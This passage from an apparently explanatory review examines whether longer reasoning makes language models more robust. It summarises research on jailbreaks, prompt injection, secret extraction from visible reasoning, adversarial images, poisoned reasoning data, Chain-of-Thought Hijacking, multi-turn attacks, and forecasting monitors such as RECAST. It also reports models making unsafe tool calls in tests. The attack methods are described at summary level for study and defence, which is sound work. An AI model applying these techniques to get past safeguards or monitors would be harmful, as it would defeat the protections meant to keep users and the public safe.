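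The researchers list four conditions for a safe response: the model must separate instructions from other text, a rule must cover the case, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule correctly. They claim that more reasoning helps only with the last.

### Requests with no clear rule

More reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. The researchers gave the automated attacker a list of harmful requests and let it reword them freely. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort, often by removing the sign of bad intent and asking for general information on the same subject. The grader counted an informative answer as a success for the attacker, even though OpenAI's policy may have allowed it. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame the mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than the model's reasoning.

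The same models did improve against a fixed set of attacks. The researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, with 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies. They scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request, and this score rose almost steadily with more reasoning. The difference seems to be that an attacker who rewords a request can turn it into one that the policy doesn't clearly allow or forbid, and longer reasoning can't then settle the case by applying the policy.

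### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer at once when it reached the limit, and if it was about to stop early, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

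The results for hidden reasoning mostly agree with OpenAI's. With the longest reasoning limit, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 75 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent with the shortest. It also protected a secret contained in its instructions about 80 per cent of the time, up from 60. More reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of them at every length. The prompts in the first two tests specified what the model should ignore or protect, but with the harmful requests it had to judge what was acceptable.

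Wu and colleagues then looked at the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. Many open models show their reasoning to the user, and a secret that appears there has leaked even if the answer omits it. Suppose every token has at least a probability p of revealing the secret, whatever came before. The chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent after 100 tokens and about 80 per cent after 16,000. A constant minimum risk is a strong assumption, since a model that has settled on a refusal might stop mentioning the secret. But in the experiments, attacks also succeeded more often when models could reason for longer. For one model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of attacks that failed to extract the secret from the reasoning fell by roughly 60 per cent as the limit rose. In the test with planted instructions,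 its score fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this second result matters less in practice, because attackers who plant instructions usually want to change the final answer.

A game program can examine a terrible move in its search tree without playing it, but when a language model calls software tools while it reasons, each call takes effect immediately. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools during their reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls 100 per cent of the time when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 87 per cent of the time when the limit was 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the test shows only that the risk exists.

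### When the model misreads its input

Attackers can also use subtly altered images to fool models that reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested an o1 model that accepts images and found that it classified altered images more accurately when it reasoned for longer. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that the improvement was small. The attack's success rate fell from 46 to 39 per cent and then levelled off.

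Their explanation is that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. They tested this explanation on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. One version had no training on altered images, one had a little and one had a lot. Each version classified 200 altered images, first directly and then after writing out its reasoning.

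| Training on altered images | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Some | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On the 200 altered images, reasoning gave the untrained version 13 more correct answers and the most heavily trained version 22 more. That difference of nine is weak evidence by itself, but the comparison with unaltered images is stronger evidence. Reasoning raised the untrained version's accuracy on unaltered images by 12.5 points, about twice its gain on altered ones. The trained versions gained as much on altered images as on unaltered ones.

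A second experiment used a stronger attacker, who could see the model's weights and adjusted the image step by step until the model gave a false answer. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt that told the model to trust the text if the image contradicted it, and they repeated the instruction up to five times. With no instruction, the attacker needed an average of 6 steps against the untrained version and 25 against the most heavily trained one. With five repetitions, the averages rose to 7 and 63. Including the instruction just once accounted for most of the increase against the heavily trained version, raising the average from 25 to 51. Repeating an instruction makes the model process more text, but it is only a crude substitute for reasoning.

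The same team then tested a model trained to reason at length, and let it write thousands of tokens per image. The long reasoning produced significant gains only after the team had retrained the part of the model that processes images. Similarly, moderate amounts of search helped KataGo defend well against rings once its network had learned to recognise the danger.

False beliefs that enter during training can also survive long reasoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes models trained on reasoning examples that an attacker had tampered with. One attack made a model insert advertisements about 80 per cent of the time, however long the model reasoned. Another taught a model a false concept. As the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, the model began to correct itself and the attack's success fell by 12 per cent. The false reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above, so longer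 reasoning was not a dependable check on what the model had learned.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An attacker can also try to change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A developer could detect this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

Reasoning can also be unproductively long, which is harder to detect by length alone. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5 per cent than when it was of median length. The researchers think that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers could cause this deliberately. Another possible explanation is that confusing prompts both lengthen the reasoning and make attacks more likely to succeed. Higher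 effort settings still helped on average, but long reasoning was not always safe.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a deliberate attack of this kind, which surrounds a harmful request with a long, harmless reasoning task. The attack succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent of tests on four models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusals weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer.

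The harmful request stays in the prompt throughout the attack, and the model could refuse it without predicting anything, but its reasoning is about something else. Of the three ways to miss a loss, this is closest to a failure of selection. The attack resembles a delaying sacrifice in chess only superficially, because it doesn't push anything past a search horizon.

The share of the reasoning that deals with safety may therefore matter more than the reasoning's total length. *RAPO* (2026) sorted the sentences in models' reasoning into those about safety and those about the task. On one set of attacks, safety sentences made up 27.9 per cent of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7 per cent when the attack succeeded. On another set, the share fell as the attacks became more complex. These figures don't show that reasoning about safety caused the refusals, because a model that is already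 going to refuse will write more about why.

### Attacks spread over many turns

Some attackers spread an attack over a whole conversation. Their early requests look acceptable and establish a harmless setting, and they ask for the harmful content only later. In each turn, the user sends a message and the model generates a reply from that message and everything said before it.

Several researchers have found that such attacks succeed more often than single prompts, but their comparisons usually change more than the number of turns.

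*AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that succeeded with 35 per cent of its requests in one turn and 86 per cent within five. The attacker saw each reply and could adjust its next message. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time over several turns, while automated single prompts succeeded only a few per cent of the time against the same models. That comparison mixes the effects of extra turns and human skill.

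*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a better-controlled test, in which one model learned by trial and error to talk another into breaking its rules. One version of the attacker could send only one message but was allowed to write more text than the other, which had up to three turns.

| Test | One turn | Several turns | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoAdv* | 35% | 86% | More attempts, with feedback |
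| *M2S*, citing earlier work | Below 10% | Above 70% | Automated attacks against human ones |
| *David vs. Goliath* | 73.1% | 77.4% | More text allowed in the single turn |

Extra attempts alone could explain the first row. An attacker that succeeds 35 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.65^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, so retries would probably succeed less often than that. Still, the 86 per cent success rate doesn't show that the attacker needed a gradual build-up. In the third row, both versions of the attacker ended up writing short messages of about 70 tokens, and the extra turns added only four points.

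In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, giving each the same number of turns, retries and starting strategies. The ranking changed substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage. They conclude that published success rates partly measure how much the attacker was allowed to search. The choice of judge, the program that decides whether an attack succeeded, also changed the results considerably.

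Two other tests suggest that length does matter. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single prompts generated for the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, the dataset groups conversations by how many turns a successful attack took, so the longest group may contain the requests that were hardest to achieve with a short attack. That would widen the gap. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then dropped sharply. The scores alone don't show whether the earlier turns had weakened the model or the attacker had just reached the harmful part of the script.

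### A reasoning model against a multi-turn attacker

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) comes closest to testing extended reasoning in this setting. Young ran an automated attack against ten models, with 100 harmful requests for each. For each request, the attacker could hold up to six conversations of up to five turns, dropping those that were going badly.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 97 of the 100 requests. Kimi K2 Thinking, which produces extended reasoning, complied with 42, the fewest of the ten models. The difference is far too large to be chance. Young attributes it to the reasoning, arguing that the two models share the same design and training data. But Moonshot AI released them as separate models, so differences in their later training could account for some of it.

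A second concern is that the attacker, DeepSeek V3.1, also judged whether its own attacks had worked. Young checked 500 conversations with an independent safety classifier, which agreed with DeepSeek on 78.8 per cent. DeepSeek called responses harmful somewhat more often than the classifier did, so the success rates may be a little too high. This seems unlikely to have produced a 55-point gap between two models graded by the same judge.

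It's doubtful that the attack was a slow trap. Successful attacks took an average of 1.6 turns on standard Kimi K2 and 1.0 on Mistral Large 3. These models usually failed almost as soon as the attacker found a suitable framing. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Young reports an average of 17.2 turns, but no single conversation could exceed five. The count must therefore include turns from several conversations, so it measures the attacker's persistence rather than the length of a plan.

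Young reviews other comparisons, which had conflicting results on whether reasoning makes models safer. In one, 34.94 per cent of attacks succeeded against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39.14 per cent against its non-reasoning counterpart. In another, large reasoning models became safer when their users switched the reasoning off. Young suggests that reasoning helps against general attacks but hurts against those that exploit the reasoning itself.

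Even Young's large difference can't show that Kimi K2 Thinking looked further ahead, because the study had no single-turn condition for the same pair of models. If reasoning had improved the model's resistance to single prompts just as much, the likely explanation would be that it read the present message better.

### Forecasting where a conversation is heading

A separate program can monitor the conversation and try to raise an alert before any harm occurs. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) defines early detection as scoring the risk of the conversation so far after every turn and raising an alert when the score passes a threshold. Such a monitor can give an early warning without predicting how the conversation will continue.

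Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, built a monitor called RECAST that does make a forecast. After each turn, it works as follows:

1. It turns each pair of request and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It combines the recent turns with any earlier ones that the latest turn makes relevant.
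3. It compares the result with the same calculation one turn earlier, to capture how the conversation is changing.
4. It estimates the probability that harmful content will first appear in one, two or three turns, or not within three.

The monitor adds the first three probabilities and raises a warning if the total is above a threshold. For example, estimates of 10, 25 and 20 per cent add up to 55 per cent, which would trigger a warning at a threshold of 50 per cent.

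Lin and colleagues trained RECAST on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations. It warned of 88.3 per cent of failures, an average of 2.41 turns before they happened, and raised false alarms on 12.3 per cent of harmless conversations. Lowering the warning threshold gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. With a threshold of 30 per cent, warnings came an average of 3.32 turns ahead and the false alarm rate was 18.6 per cent, compared with 2.07 turns and 9.8 per cent at a threshold of 70 per cent.

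A false alarm rate of 12.3 per cent would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, RECAST would raise about 139 false alarms for every attack it caught. The real ratio might be lower, because the researchers deliberately included harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, which are harder than most to tell apart from attacks.

The researchers also used the warnings to defend three older models against four automated attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time on average. RECAST reduced this to 45.9 per cent. THRD, a defence that reads the conversation's history but doesn't forecast, reduced it to 45.7 per cent, so forecasting gave no advantage over reading the history in this test. When the researchers added a filter that checks the model's replies, the rate fell to 40.4 per cent.

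These numbers fit poorly with the 88.3 per cent. If RECAST had warned of that share of failures and each warning had stopped the attack, the attacks' success rate should have fallen to around 8 per cent, but it fell by only about a third. RECAST may have warned less reliably in live conversations, since two of the four attacks were of kinds it had not trained on, or some attacks may have continued after a warning.

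### What the monitors may be detecting

One of RECAST's successes shows how a forecast can depend on something already visible. In a pair of conversations about car theft, both users spent four turns asking how to prevent it, and RECAST put the risk at 11 per cent or less. On the fifth turn, one user began to steer the answers towards cars' weak points, and RECAST's estimate jumped to 85 per cent, one turn before the harmful reply. Lin and colleagues rightly present this as a successful early warning, but RECAST gave no useful signal while the two conversations looked alike, and it reacted as soon as the text changed.

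A monitor can also score well by picking up accidental features of the test data. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) traced each conversation's path through a space in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. Simple classifiers then identified attacks almost perfectly, but largely because their input also included the total number of turns, which isn't available while a conversation is still in progress. Given only the first few turns, the method still predicted the outcome better than chance and more reliably than standard filters. Lin and colleagues reduced the same problem by matching the lengths of their harmful and harmless conversations.

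None of these experiments distinguishes looking ahead from better judgment of the present text. RECAST learns which conversations tend to end badly, but it does not write out possible future turns and evaluate them, as a game search would. An experienced moderator reading the same text might call many of these conversations suspicious without making any forecast.

The nearest thing to a test of looking ahead is a comparison of two forecasting ranges. When Lin and colleagues trained RECAST to predict harm up to three turns ahead instead of one, the share of failures it warned of early rose from 83.3 to 88.3 per cent, and its false alarms fell from 18.2 to 12.3 per cent. But the longer range also gave the monitor more examples of conversations labelled as dangerous and changed what the risk score meant, so the improvement may not be due to looking ahead. A cleaner experiment would give two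 monitors the same conversations, the same network and the same amount of computation. One would judge the conversation so far, and the other would generate likely continuations and judge those. If the second gave earlier warnings at the same rate of false alarms, the improvement could be attributed to looking ahead.

### When it is too late to refuse

A multi-turn attack resembles the horizon effect in that the attacker benefits late and each earlier step can look harmless. A filter that checks one message at a time will miss such an attack, much as a short search misses a threat beyond its depth. But the information the filter lacks is in earlier messages, so reading further back would fix the problem without any prediction. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues for monitors that read the whole dialogue, because an attacker can split a harmful intention across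 several messages.

The comparison fails mainly because the last chance to escape comes at different times. KataGo loses its ring because it must act several moves before the capture, when its network still scores the ring as safe. In tests such as Young's, an attack succeeds when a single reply contains the harmful content. The model's last chance to refuse is in that reply, when it has the whole conversation as input, so it doesn't need to predict the harmful request in advance, however gradually the attacker builds up to it.

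Two cases more closely resemble the ring in Go. An attacker might collect several answers that are harmless separately and combine them outside the conversation. A model that acts for its user, by sending messages or changing files, might also take a step that it can't undo long before the damage appears. In both cases, refusing the final request would be too late, however carefully the model read it, but a good forecast earlier could prevent the harm. To measure how far ahead the model would need to forecast, researchers would have to mark the last point at which a refusal would still have helped, as Pelrine marked KataGo's last winning move, and count the turns from there to the harm.
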